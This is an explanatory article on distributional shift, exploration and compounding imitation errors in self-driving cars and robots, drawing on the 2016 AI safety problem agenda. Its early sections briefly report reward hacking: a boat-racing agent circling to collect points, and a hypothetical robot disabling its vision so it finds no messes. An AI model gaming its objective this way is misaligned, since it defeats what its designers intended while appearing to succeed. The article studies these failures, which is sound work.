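# Distributional shift in self-driving cars and robots: how learned systems fail with the right objective

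## What are the two ways a learned system can fail?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Driverless cars and many robots depend on such programs. When one of them causes harm that its makers did not intend, they may have given it the wrong goal, or the goal may be sound but the system can't pursue it safely because it learned too little or learned in the wrong setting. This distinction goes back to a 2016 research agenda, and two cases from that year illustrate it clearly.

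OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a program that scored well would also race well. Instead, it circled in an isolated lagoon and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

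The other case is a thought experiment. In an interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), the machine-learning researcher Amodei imagined a robot that learns to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and to avoid metal obstacles. Its owners then put it to work in an office, where the same chemicals do damage. The robot's goal may be right, and as long as it penalizes damage, some training in offices would fix the problem. More training would not have fixed the boat's behavior, because the boat was already very good at what its score rewarded.

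### How a car learns to drive

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to keep to its lane on a 250-metre section of road. At each step, the car's computer received an image from a single forward-facing camera and the current speed and steering angle, then returned a new steering angle and a target speed. The learned rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. The Twizy's policy was a small neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Those numbers began at random values, so the car started with no driving ability.

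Training is the process that adjusts the numbers, and it needs a formal score to push up or down. That score is the objective function. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei gave as examples the share of words that a speech recogniser gets right or wrong and the probability that a Go-playing program wins its game. Engineers call the score a loss if training should lower it and a reward if training should raise it. The Twizy's reward was its forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took control, so the total came to roughly the distance the car covered before a human had to step in. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

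r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kendall and colleagues set γ to 0.9, which means that a reward ten steps ahead counted for about 35 percent of an immediate one.

The word "expected" refers to an average over the situations the car meets, which during training all came from one short piece of road. A system's training distribution is the range of situations it learns from and how often each occurs. Its deployment distribution is the range it meets in use, again with frequencies. Distributional shift is a difference between the two, and it can greatly change the average even when the reward formula stays the same.

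Reinforcement learning is learning by acting and collecting rewards. The main alternative is supervised learning, in which the system learns to give the right answer from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "dog" or "cat". Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that supervised learning has a static, one-off quality. In reinforcement learning, the system repeatedly acts and its surroundings respond, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

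A policy that only repeated its best guess would learn little, so Kendall and colleagues added random disturbances to the car's chosen actions during training and switched them off for tests. This is a form of exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. They had to tune the disturbances carefully, because larger ones exposed the car to more situations but were harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

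The Twizy can illustrate each of these failures. Its developers pointed out a possible flaw in their own reward: a car rewarded for distance may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. Better training would only make it better at avoiding them. Even with a faultless reward, the car could fail if someone moved it from its 250 metres of road to a city street at night. The network would still output a steering angle for every image, though its training had not prepared it for that setting. While the car was still learning, a random disturbance at a bad moment could also have sent it off the road, which is one reason a person sat ready to take over.

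Wrong objectives are common in research on driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous cars. They judged that 13 rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive, when a sound reward would measure only the outcome of the drive. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, others for passing other vehicles, and one for steering straight at all times. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over even when that is the safe response to a pedestrian acting unpredictably near the road. A car that drives badly in an unusual situation may therefore have had the wrong objective from the start. The reviewers acknowledged that sorting rewards this way involves some judgement, and the systems were built for research, not sold to the public.

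### The classification of 2016

The vocabulary for sorting such faults comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines accidents as cases where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts them into three categories according to where things went wrong.

- The designer chose the wrong objective function. The criterion is strict: maximising the function leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".
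- The designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but cannot afford to do so often. The system must extrapolate from a few samples and may do it badly.
- The designer wrote down the correct objective, one that would yield the right behaviour "were the system to have perfect beliefs". Harm follows anyway, because the system acts on "insufficient or poorly curated training data or an insufficiently expressive model", meaning a model too simple to represent what it has to learn.

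Under these heads stand five research problems, which the paper illustrates with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Where the fault lies | Research problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Wrong objective | Avoiding reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
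| Right objective, too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| Right objective, trouble in learning | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Right objective, trouble in learning | Robustness to distributional shift | Use methods from one workplace in another where they are dangerous |

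Side effects and reward hacking both occur because the designer wrote the wrong objective. Side effects arise when the objective covers one task in a large environment and so gives no weight to anything else in it, such as the vase. Reward hacking arises when the objective has an easy solution that formally satisfies it but defeats its purpose, as with the circling boat. Anthropic later used the boat example to introduce "specification gaming", its term for satisfying the letter of the training but not the spirit.

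Scalable oversight, which the paper's abstract calls "scalable supervision", is the problem of training a system when people can't give it good feedback often enough. A robot that asked every person in the building about every object it found would always do the right thing, but no one would sell such a robot, as Amodei remarks in Conn's transcript. So it has to guess from a few answers, and the right guess can depend on small details. A concert ticket on a desk, for example, is rubbish if the concert was yesterday but may be the most valuable thing there if the concert is tomorrow.

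Amodei and colleagues illustrate distributional shift with a robot that moves between workplaces. In their overview it goes from an office to a factory, and in their later discussion it brings harsh cleaning materials from the factory to an office. They also describe a robot that meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap.

### From three heads to two

A year later, Amodei described the problems to Wiblin in two groups instead of three. In the first, the system lacks the right objective function. In the second, it has the right one, but "something goes wrong in the process of learning or training the system". He placed scalable supervision in the first group, where the paper had already counted it "to a lesser extent".

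The likely reason for the move is that a robot trained on a substitute for detailed human judgment is in effect learning the wrong objective. If it is impractical for a person to evaluate every cleaned room in detail, training has to rely on something easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The classification is imperfect because bad extrapolation from a few samples also seems like a failure of learning, and later writers have drawn the boundary between the two kinds of failure differently.

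Amodei gave Wiblin distributional shift and adversarial examples as examples of trouble in learning. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a system err. He did not mention exploration there, but the abstract by Amodei and colleagues groups it with distributional shift under "undesirable behavior during the learning process". That phrase fits exploration better than shift, which often occurs after training has ended. Their longer description, which refers to insufficient training data, covers both.

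In the interviews Amodei also described cases of shift in working software. A speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe Americans perfectly and do terribly with a British or Indian accent. Google's photo software labelled a Black person as a gorilla, an error that Amodei attributed partly to training photographs in which most of the people were white. He did not blame the objective in either case, which was to get the words or the labels right. He was troubled most that the photo network gave no warning that its input was unlike the photographs it had been trained on.

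In both distributional shift and unsafe exploration, a system does damage that its objective counts as bad because it doesn't know enough to avoid it. Distributional shift occurs when the system's circumstances change, as when someone moves a robot or snow falls on the road, and its inputs stop resembling those in training. Unsafe exploration results from the system's own attempts to learn, which can do serious damage, as when a robot helicopter tries out its propellers and crashes. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei compared this to a child who presses a button on a stove without knowing that it lights a flame. The child may be learning in exactly the right way and still burn someone.

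Engineers decide when a machine explores, so they can put a safety driver in the seat or choose an empty road. They don't choose when a distributional shift happens, and a system may be highly confident and wrong during one. Reducing the risk from exploration can also increase the risk from shift. A car that never leaves the middle of the lane while learning is safer during training, but it may not learn how to get back there. Kendall and colleagues disturbed their car's actions partly to gather experience outside the narrow range that a finished policy would meet, and so make the car more robust, meaning better able to keep behaving acceptably when conditions change.

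### An agenda for research

The 2016 classification was a plan for research, and its evidence was thin. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. The cleaning robot was hypothetical, and the boat was in a video game. Amodei told Wiblin that much of the machine-learning community had thought AI safety was about machines that turn on their creators, and that he wanted problems researchers could test on existing systems.

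Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) soon followed with tests in nine small environments on chessboard-like grids. They gave each environment a performance function alongside the usual reward, so that they could measure whether an agent, the program choosing the moves, behaved safely as well as how much reward it collected. Research priorities have since changed, and newer agendas include *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting in May 2026. The list of five problems is now a historical document, but the distinction it was based on has outlasted it.

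Amodei worked on both kinds of failure. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) lists his team's two areas as robustness and alignment, where alignment means making systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) reports that Amodei thought much of the danger from advanced AI came from the difficulty of specifying complex goals, and that researchers had studied how to do this far less than they had studied prediction and action.

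He told Wiblin that powerful systems might go wrong because people specify their goals badly, or because the systems are "unreliable in the way that self driving cars are unreliable". By his estimate, such cars had been 99.9 percent safe for almost a decade and needed to be 99.999 percent safe. He didn't say whether he meant per mile, per trip or something else, so the figures can't be treated as measurements. Taken at face value, they mean that a car that fails once in a thousand tries has to become a hundred times more reliable, even if its objective was right from the start.

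## What changes when a system leaves its training environment?

A failure rate such as one in a thousand is an average over a particular mix of situations. The theory of distributional shift describes which part of that mix has changed, and it is simplest for systems trained on labelled examples.

Let x be what the system receives, such as a camera image, and y the right answer for it, such as "cyclist" or "brake". Write p₀(x, y) for the probability of such a pair in the training distribution and p∗(x, y) for its probability in the deployment distribution. If h(x) is the system's output and the loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad that output is, there are two averages to compare:

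R₀ = the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over p₀

R∗ = the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over p∗

Training lowers R₀, but other road users are exposed to R∗. Shift means that p₀ and p∗ differ. The probability of a pair (x, y) can be written as p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), where the bar means "given". In the usual kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
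|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right answer for each input | Night |
| Label shift | How often each answer is right | What each kind of object looks like | A city with more cyclists |
| Concept shift | The right answer for the same input | The inputs, in the pure case | A country that drives on the left |

### Night, cyclists and the left-hand side

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision system trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, but such images were rare in the system's training data.

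In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) took a ready-made object detector and set its confidence threshold, the score below which it discards a possible object, so that it would miss at most 20 percent of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back within the 20 percent limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

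In label shift, which is less obvious, the mix of objects changes but each kind of object looks the same as before. Suppose a fifth of the roadside objects in a system's training images are cyclists, and the system looks for a two-wheeled outline. The outline appears in 90 percent of the images of cyclists and in 10 percent of the others, mostly parked bicycles. In training, an object with that outline is a cyclist 69 percent of the time. In a city where half of the objects are cyclists, the figure is 90 percent. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that the label shift assumption suits recognition tasks because objects cause images.

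Under concept shift, an answer that was right in training becomes wrong for the same input. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about regional traffic rules, includes a rulebook for Singapore under which drivers keep left by default and may turn left on red only after a full stop and where a sign permits it. On an unmarked two-way road, a car given the same camera image should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore.

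Whether a move abroad counts as concept shift depends on what the input x contains. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver only on maps of American cities and then tested it on maps of Singapore. It scored 0.747 for realistic driving, against 0.748 for a driver whose training included Singapore. The policy received the layout and direction of nearby lanes instead of camera images, so following the lane was correct in both countries. Wu and colleagues credit the result to varied training conditions and to rewards for progress along whatever road the car is on. For a system that has to infer from images which side of the road to drive on, the same move could be a concept shift.

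Moving a system to a new place usually causes more than one kind of shift. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a camera-based driving network trained only on Boston data planned paths that averaged 0.61 metres from the recorded ones in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01 percent to between 0.10 and 0.51 percent. Driving on the other side of the road explains only part of such a gap. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that mirroring the map, so that left-hand traffic looks like right-hand traffic, only modestly improved policies trained to imitate human drivers. The remaining difference probably comes from junction layouts, lane widths and traffic density. Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to Britain under covariate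 shift, because the vehicles, weather and roads are different, but the move also involves concept shift.

### A worked example

Take covariate shift alone, with invented numbers. Daytime supplies 95 percent of a car's training images and night the other 5 percent. The finished system makes an error on 1 percent of day images and 12 percent of night images, so under training conditions its average error is

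0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.55%.

A taxi company then runs the car half by day and half by night:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 12% = 6.5%.

The error rate has more than quadrupled, even though the network is the same and neither day nor night images have become harder. Night images accounted for 39 percent of the errors in the training mix and now account for 92 percent. Before release, engineers usually test a network on images held back from the training set. That test would have given an error rate of 1.55 percent, and a larger test of the same kind would only have made that estimate more precise.

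There is a standard correction called importance weighting, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace to work that Shimodaira published in 2000. It multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = p∗(x) / p₀(x),

so that inputs count for more if they are commoner in deployment than in training. To see why this works, write out the weighted average over the training distribution:

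Σ p₀(x) p₀(y|x) × [p∗(x) / p₀(x)] × ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ p∗(x) p₀(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y).

The p₀(x) terms cancel. Under covariate shift p₀(y|x) equals p∗(y|x), so what remains is exactly the deployment error R∗. In the example, a day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a night image gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The weighted error is then

0.95 × 0.53 × 1% + 0.05 × 10 × 12% = 6.5%.

Engineers can therefore work out the deployment error without any labelled images from deployment, and they can retrain the system on the weighted loss so that mistakes at night count more. Both require knowing the weights. Here engineers only need to know how much of the driving happens at night, but for raw images they would have to estimate the weights from examples, and Kimura and Hino warn that such estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart.

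### What reweighting costs

Even perfect weights have a price, because a few examples end up carrying much of the total. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, express it as the share of the data that is still effective:

(Σ wᵢ)² / (n Σ wᵢ²),

where n is the number of examples and wᵢ is the weight of example i. With 10,000 images, 9,500 have a weight of 0.526 and 500 have a weight of 10. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the share is 10,000² / (10,000 × 52,600), or about 19 percent. The weighted estimate is roughly as reliable as one from 1,900 images collected in deployment. Half of the total weight rests on 500 pictures taken at night.

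The effective share shrinks further when training and deployment differ in more ways. Maia Polo and Vicente proved that describing the inputs in more detail can never raise the share and may lower it. If rain also went from 5 percent of training to half of deployment, independently of the time of day, the share would be 19 percent of 19 percent, or less than 4 percent. A camera image contains many more features than darkness and rain, and differences in those could lower the share further.

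Kimura and Hino describe ways to make the weights less extreme, such as raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots in the day and night example raises the effective share from 19 to 72 percent. This makes the error estimate steadier, but after dividing by the average weight, the estimate is about 3.1 percent, while the true error is 6.5 percent.

### Snow

Now suppose that deployment is 45 percent day, 45 percent night and 10 percent snow, and that the training data contain no snow at all. The weight for snow would be 0.1 divided by zero, and in any case there is no snowy image to attach it to. A weighted average over the training images gives

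0.45 × 1% + 0.45 × 12% = 5.85%,

which simply leaves the snow out. The true error is 5.85 percent plus a tenth of whatever the error is in snow, so it could be anything from 5.85 to 15.85 percent. Without an assumption about how snow resembles other conditions, the training data can't narrow that range.

The derivation of importance weighting therefore requires that every input possible in deployment also be possible in training. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, note that reweighting can perform badly when this condition fails, and also when it holds but the weights are very large. Their alternative weights both the training and deployment examples, which increases the effective sample size, but no set of weights can supply the correct answers for snow that the training data lacks.

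Snow is also a problem for the definitions. If training has no snowy images, p₀(y|x) has no determinate value for them, so it is meaningless to ask whether the right answer changed between training and deployment. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift can then take arbitrary values. Their replacement pairs deployment inputs mostly with nearby training inputs and compares the right answers within each pair. This is well defined, but they use labelled data to estimate it, and whether a snowy road is near a wet one depends on how one measures distance between images.

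A car can encounter conditions it wasn't trained on without leaving its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its maker intends it to operate. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare European traffic sign, which is inside the domain of a car built for the European market, unlike a Chinese sign, but may appear in too few training images for the car to learn it. Similarly, a company could promise that its cars handle snow before it has collected training images of snow.

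### Why the assumption can't be tested without labels

Importance weighting assumes that p(y|x) is the same in training and deployment. Unlabelled images from deployment can show that the inputs have changed, but they can't be used to test this assumption because they don't come with the correct answers.

The cyclist example shows how much the error rate can depend on the kind of shift. Suppose the system labels an object a cyclist whenever it finds a two-wheeled outline. In training, it finds the outline in 26 percent of images and mislabels 10 percent of all objects. In the new city, it finds the outline in 50 percent of images. This could be label shift, where half of the objects are now cyclists but cyclists look the same as before, and the error stays at 10 percent. It could also be covariate shift, where the city has more bicycles of every sort, ridden and parked in the same proportions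 as in training. The error then rises to about 17 percent because the system mistakes many more parked bicycles for cyclists. If the outline is all the system extracts from an image, unlabelled images can't distinguish the two cases, but a few hundred labelled ones probably would.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment without assumptions that fix p∗(y|x), even with complete knowledge of the training distribution p₀(x, y) and the distribution of deployment inputs p∗(x). They also built a method that predicts accuracy from the network's confidence, and in their experiments its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem implies that this method must fail for some kinds of shift, and one can't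 tell from the unlabelled data alone which kind has occurred.

The ambiguity matters less when images are clear. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that the assumptions behind covariate shift and label shift can both hold if the input fully determines the label. A sharp photograph of a cyclist, for example, has the same label in any city. The ambiguity matters more for distant, dark or half-hidden objects, which a driving system is also most likely to get wrong.

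Concept shift is harder still, because the training data now supports the wrong behaviour. Giving more weight to training images that resemble Singapore's streets would only make a Boston-trained car keep to the right more reliably. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any learned model and concludes that coping with it requires a later phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

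### Confident and wrong

The photo software that troubled Amodei gave no warning of unfamiliar input, as is common. A typical classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers commonly read the largest of these numbers as the classifier's confidence. Ordinary training adjusts the numbers only on training inputs, so their values on other inputs are a by-product of that training.

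Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network gives answers with confidence approaching 100 percent as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a single linear formula in each. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the scores for the possible answers grow in proportion to distance, and so, in almost every direction, does the gap between the highest score and the rest. With two possible answers, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73 percent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

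The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image therefore can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. But experiments have found overconfidence on images too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that networks for satellite pictures made confident errors on an average of 9.9 percent of test images under shift. Setting aside the tenth of the images with the lowest confidence would normally raise accuracy on the rest. That gain fell to zero as the shift became more severe, and for the most overconfident networks, setting those images aside lowered accuracy.

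Recalibration, which adjusts confidence to match observed accuracy, has the same weakness if engineers fit it to familiar data. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), which tested its own approach on a small physical car, notes that the standard method, rescaling every score by one fitted number, is much less effective under shift.

Some errors don't produce a confidence score to check. When a detector misses a pedestrian, its output looks the same as it would for an empty road. Taylor and colleagues write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". A policy that outputs only a steering angle also doesn't indicate how uncertain it is, unless its designers add a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

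### Shift without an opponent

Unlike nightfall or snow, adversarial examples need an attacker. The attacker starts with an input x that the system handles correctly and searches for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, that makes h(x + δ) wrong. The change is too small to alter the right answer, and a person may not notice it. Hein and colleagues call this a "related but different problem" from a system being confident on inputs far from the training data, since an adversarial image can be very close to a training image.

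An average error rate is a poor guide to how well a network resists such attacks. If a network gets 1 percent of daytime images wrong, an attacker can start from any of the other 99 percent and look for a small change that causes an error. Training on more night images should reduce errors at night, but an attacker can search for new failures after every round of retraining. Conversely, a network that withstands tiny changes to its pixels may still fail in snow if its training images included none.

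The two problems overlap. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered by the worst small changes a search can find. Hein and colleagues applied the same search to images of random noise and trained their networks to have low confidence on the results. This made the networks less confident on noise, on photographs unrelated to their task, and in some cases on adversarial examples.

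## Why do a learned driver's small errors grow?

A learned driver can get into unfamiliar situations through its own steering, as well as through outside changes such as night or snow. If it turns slightly too early, the next camera image shows the road from an angle that may be missing from its training data, which makes another error more likely.

The problem is worst in behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Engineers record a person driving, pair each camera image with the steering angle the person chose, and train a network to predict the angle from the image. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the car doesn't have to experiment on the road. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes imitation as the mainstream industrial approach to autonomous driving, and accumulating errors as its critical challenge. The objective isn't at fault, since a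 policy that chose the expert's action in every situation would drive as well as the expert.

A learned driver's policy affects the deployment distribution p∗, which the formulas for covariate shift treat as given. The policy is trained on images from the expert's driving, but in deployment its own driving determines which images it sees. Engineers can't calculate importance weights in advance because they don't know where the policy will take the car until it drives, and retraining the policy changes where the car goes.

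### A van that had never left the centre of the road

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University dealt with this problem around 1990. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van using video images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network learned in about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

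A competent driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contained no images from a van drifting towards the verge and no examples of how to bring it back. Pomerleau used software to generate 14 more images from each camera image, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, he used a simple model of how the van turned to adjust the steering angle so that it would take the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for.

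Other gaps in the training data also caused problems. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes an earlier version that learned from computer-drawn roads. When those roads curved less than the test road, the network failed on sharp bends. When the network trained on live video, a long straight stretch could make it lose its ability to take curves, so he kept a store of 200 images and replaced only 15 at a time.

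### How the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad the effects of a cloned policy's mistakes can become. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is off the road. On the expert's recorded drives, the policy's action differs from the expert's at an average rate of ε per step.

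Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation that the recordings cover. After that, a low error rate on the recordings guarantees nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. Write εₜ for the chance of a mistake at step t of the expert's drive. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ, and it can spoil at most the T − t + 1 steps that are left. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

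Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε.

Take ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is 40 seconds of driving at the 25 images per second that ALVINN could process. If each mistake costs only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1 steps. If one mistake spoils every later step as well, step t is good only when the policy has made no mistake so far. The expected loss is then

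Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≈ 48 steps.

The policy has a 9.5 percent chance of making a mistake during the drive, and when it does, it loses about half the drive on average. Doubling the length of the drive raises the expected loss from 48 steps to about 187, while the expected loss with harmless mistakes rises only from 0.1 to 0.2.

The general limit, T²ε, is 100 steps in this example, which is higher than 48 because it allows for early mistakes. If all the risk fell on the first step, the policy would have a 0.1 probability of failing there and losing all 1,000 steps, for an average loss of exactly 100. So the limit can't be improved without further assumptions, though a real car can often recover from a small mistake.

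### DAgger

Later that year, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed letting the learner find the missing situations itself. Their method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the computer records the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
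3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. Engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take the controls for a random share of the steps. This keeps a poor policy from filling the training data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

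The cost then grows only linearly with T if the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action by the policy can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If ε is now the policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε. An expert who can always get back on course within a few steps keeps u small, however long the drive. With u = 10, the extra cost in the example above is at most one step. But if a single wrong action can put the car in a ditch that even the expert can't get out of, u may be close to T and the limit returns to T²ε.

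DAgger also can't guarantee a low ε by itself, because some policy of the chosen type must be able to match the expert across all the situations collected. The number of rounds the proof requires also grows roughly in proportion to uT.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. With ordinary behaviour cloning, more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its play included no examples of getting unstuck.

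On a real road, step 2 means letting an unfinished policy drive, which carries some of the risks of exploration. Step 3 can also be awkward because a person has to judge the right steering angle without feeling the car respond.

### What later theory changed

For 14 years the T²ε result made long drives look like an inherent problem for behaviour cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that weakens this conclusion. The result concerns training with the log loss, which penalises a network more the less probability it gave to the expert's action.

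The newer guarantee is based on errors over whole drives. Let δ be the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is at most δ times the largest possible loss for a whole drive. More recorded drives reduce δ, and longer drives need not raise it, because each one also supplies more examples of the same driving rule. If each step can add a loss of up to 1, the expected loss over T steps is at most δT, which is linear in T. If engineers instead fix the maximum loss for a whole drive, the limit doesn't depend on the drive's length. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, because they hold the error rate per step fixed, so δ grows with the length of the drive. The newer guarantee also assumes that the network can represent the expert's rule.

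In both results, the error rate is how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for the buttons of a video game, but a learned steering angle will almost never exactly equal the expert's, so a policy that is always off by a hundredth of a degree has an error rate of 100 percent. For continuous actions such as steering, the size of each error matters, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that small errors can grow much faster than T².

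Their main theorem concerns systems that look easy to control. The effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, whether or not the expert is acting, and the expert's rule is smooth and uses no randomness. The learner has only recordings of the expert and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. The theorem covers learned policies that are smooth, have no memory of earlier steps, and use either no randomness or the same random noise everywhere. For any method that produces such policies, there is a problem on which the policy's error over T steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power T, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130.

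Suppose, as a simplified example, that a machine should keep a quantity x at zero. Each step multiplies x by a fixed number, either 1.1 or −1.1, and then adds the policy's correction. The expert holds x at exactly zero, so the recordings are the same for both multipliers. Near zero, a smooth policy's correction is roughly kx for some k, so the overall multiplier is either 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. An error shrinks only if the overall multiplier is between −1 and 1, and no k achieves this for both systems. With k = −0.6, for example, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1.7, so an error shrinks in the first system and grows in the second. In this example, x also grows if the policy does nothing. The full proof uses a system in which doing nothing would be safe but would not copy the expert.

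Behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues also got better results from action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions before using a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual argument for chunking, that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. A follow-up to the Simchowitz work, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), found that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can supply enough examples of recovery. In theory, this makes DAgger's repeated questions to the expert unnecessary. Pomerleau's altered images served the same purpose, but with noise the expert actually leaves the usual path and corrects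 the error.

For some systems in which disturbances grow unless someone corrects them, no method that learns only from recordings can keep its errors from growing exponentially. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real cars or robots behave this way.

### Copying the brake light

A cloned policy can also fail because it learned to rely on the wrong part of its input. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a car whose camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light almost perfectly predicts braking, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake.

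As an invented example, suppose the driver brakes in 5 percent of the images, for 20 images at a time. A policy that copies the light misses the first image of each stop, when the light isn't on yet, and brakes for one image too many at the end. That is 2 errors for every 20 images of braking, so the policy agrees with the driver on 99.5 percent of all images. Testing it on held-back recordings wouldn't expose the problem, because the light predicts braking equally well in them. On the road, however, the policy brakes only if the light is already on, and the light comes on only when the policy brakes, so the car never stops.

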